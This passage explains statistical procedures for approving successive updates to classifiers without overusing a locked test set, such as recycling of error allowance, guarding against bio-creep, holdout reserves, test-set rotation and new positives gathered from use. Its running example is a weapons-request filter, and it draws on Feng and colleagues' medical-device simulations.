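The standard correction has the opposite fault, because it rejects too many good modifications. Fifteen tests have 32,767 possible histories. If the company divides a 10% allowance equally among them, each test may carry a risk of only 0.0003%, so a real improvement has to be very large to pass.

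Feng and colleagues recover some of this loss by recycling. When a test approves a modification, that test's share of the allowance passes to later tests. The share is lost if the test rejects the modification. Passing the share on does not raise the probability of at least one bad approval. If the approved modification was acceptable, the test made no error and its share is still available. If it was unacceptable, the procedure has already made the error that the allowance was meant to prevent, and a second error in the same series does not count again.

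In the most favourable case, the weapons company expects every update to pass and agrees to stop using the test set at the first failure. It can then assign the whole 5% to the first update. If that update passes, the 5% moves to the second, and so on. This works because the company cannot approve any update with true recall below 95% without approving the first such update in the planned series, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A zero-miss test with 59 positives is therefore enough for ten updates, or for any number, as long as they all pass. Dividing the 5% equally among 1,023 histories would take 194 positives.

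However, one failure ends the series, and a filter with 98% recall fails a test that allows no misses on 59 positives 70% of the time. The company would do better with a test that allows six misses on 234 positives. It could also keep part of the allowance for tests that follow a failure. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues gave 80% of the recycled share to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one that would follow if that test failed, and so on.

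Two further procedures use the similarity between versions. If two models make nearly the same errors, testing both adds little to the risk of testing one, so the procedure can deduct less for the second model. The first procedure applies this to each run of rejections after an approval. For the second procedure, the developer specifies in advance exactly how to produce hypothetical updates, including the data stream and the tuning method. The more closely the real modifications resemble the planned ones, the smaller the correction. Nobody deploys the planned models or sees their scores, because that would reveal more about the test set.

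A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. This time the developer retrained a model on a growing stream of data and submitted it for testing whenever its estimated chance of approval exceeded 50%, up to 15 times on the same 800 cases.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Standard correction | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, with similarity within runs of rejections | 5 |
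| Recycling, with a planned series of updates | 5.5 |

Most of the gain comes from recycling, which is also the simplest of the three to apply. The final model's average AUC was 0.80 under the last procedure and 0.75 under the standard correction, so excessive caution would have left users with a worse model.

Feng and colleagues also tried the procedures on records from intensive care, where a model had to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead. They trained the first model on 40 admissions, added more one at a time, and used 500 others to test up to 15 updates. Each update had to improve AUC and predict the right overall rate of low blood pressure. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then slowed down.

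These procedures do not report the measured performance of an approved model. Feng and colleagues partly address this by requiring each modification to show an improvement 0.01 larger after each approval, so the number of approvals gives a lower limit on the total improvement. The weapons company could similarly test for 95% recall first and then, after a pass, for 96%.

### Decline over successive updates

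Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a slow decline, even if every test uses new data. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, after trials that required each new drug to be not much worse than the last one approved.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to medical classifiers. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than five percentage points on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each proposal was acceptable on its own, but any two in a row lowered both measures.

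| Approval policy | Average number of updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model only | about 9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, with a limit on errors | about 1 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update only with the first model prevented the decline in this simulation but failed in another, where the models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Because updates only had to match the weak first model, the manufacturer approved the worse ones too and finished with a sensitivity of about 75%. Comparing each update with every approved version, or with only the last one, led to a final sensitivity of about 80%. Comparing with all approved versions is the safest of these rules because it did well in both simulations.

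The weapons filter has some protection because each version must show a recall of at least 95%. But recall could still fall from 99% to 96%, which would quadruple the misses. To keep an improvement, the company has to raise the pass mark after achieving it or test each new filter against the best earlier one.

### A reserve for the final claim

For most developers, the simplest scheme is to split the locked positives at random and keep one part, the reserve, unopened until the filter is finished. They can use the other part freely during development, whether with a pass-or-fail budget or as an ordinary development set.

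With 234 positives in the reserve, the company can allow six misses as before, without any correction for earlier tests on the other part. It can also publish the exact number of misses and the lower bound, since no later test depends on keeping them secret. Nakkiran and Błasiok likewise suggest that scientists keep a small extra holdout set to calculate publishable p-values for the hypotheses that have passed.

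The scheme breaks down when the filter fails. A filter with 98% recall fails this test about one time in five, and its developers will want to try again because they have a release date and strongly believe they were unlucky. If they improve the filter and test it on the same reserve again, the result is no better than that of any other reused test. The company can plan for this by allowing two attempts from the start, each with a risk of 2.5%, and reporting only pass or fail after the first. It then needs a reserve of 312 positives, with up to eight misses allowed.

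A reserve also becomes outdated, so after a long development period it may support a claim only about requests from the time it was collected. As with any split, near copies have to stay on the same side, and so do requests from the same user.

### Rotation

A company that releases filters regularly can rotate its data. It puts new positives into the locked set, tests a filter on them, and then gives the whole set to the developers, who can read the misses and train on them. The company must have another locked set by the next release. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows for dividing new data among training, validation and test sets as a model develops.

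The system that Hubis and colleagues built tracks how much developers may have learned from the test set, and requests a new one as soon as it can no longer guarantee the accuracy of its results. People who label the data can read the test set but developers cannot, so the guarantee assumes that the two groups don't discuss it outside the system. In a small company, where the same expert may write test requests and advise the developers, that assumption could easily fail.

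Replacing only part of the set saves work, but it is unsafe once developers have seen the misses. Suppose the company replaces 117 of its 234 positives, and the developers have patched the filter to catch all 117 that remain. The filter can then miss six of the new positives and still pass. A filter that catches exactly 95% of new positives will pass about 63% of the time, instead of at most 5%. The company should either score the new positives alone, with a miss limit set for that number of positives, or keep the misses secret from developers and count the old results against a pass-or-fail budget.

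Removing only the positives that developers have read doesn't solve the problem either. If the filter missed nine of 234 and the keepers delete those nine, the filter is already known to catch all of the remaining 225. It is better to choose a random part of the set before the test, show developers the misses from that part to study, and never use that part for a claim again.

### New positives from use

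Positives that arrive after developers freeze a filter are independent of it without any firewall, because they didn't exist when the developers made their choices. They also reflect what users are asking now. The approval policies with error limits in the 2019 simulations rely on this independence, testing each update only on data collected after the manufacturer proposed it.

Collecting positives is slow. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a company that labels 1,000 random requests a day will find about one a day, so it will take nearly eight months to collect 234. Collecting only flagged or reported requests would be faster, but it would hide misses, as other forms of enrichment do.

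Using the filter can also change the data. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer. Its results will probably influence what patients and doctors do next, which may make the true diagnosis impossible to measure. A weapons filter has a similar effect when it blocks a request and the user rewords it or leaves. To limit this, the company can run a new filter beside the old one for a while, recording its outputs without acting on them, and have people label a random sample of requests without seeing either filter's output.
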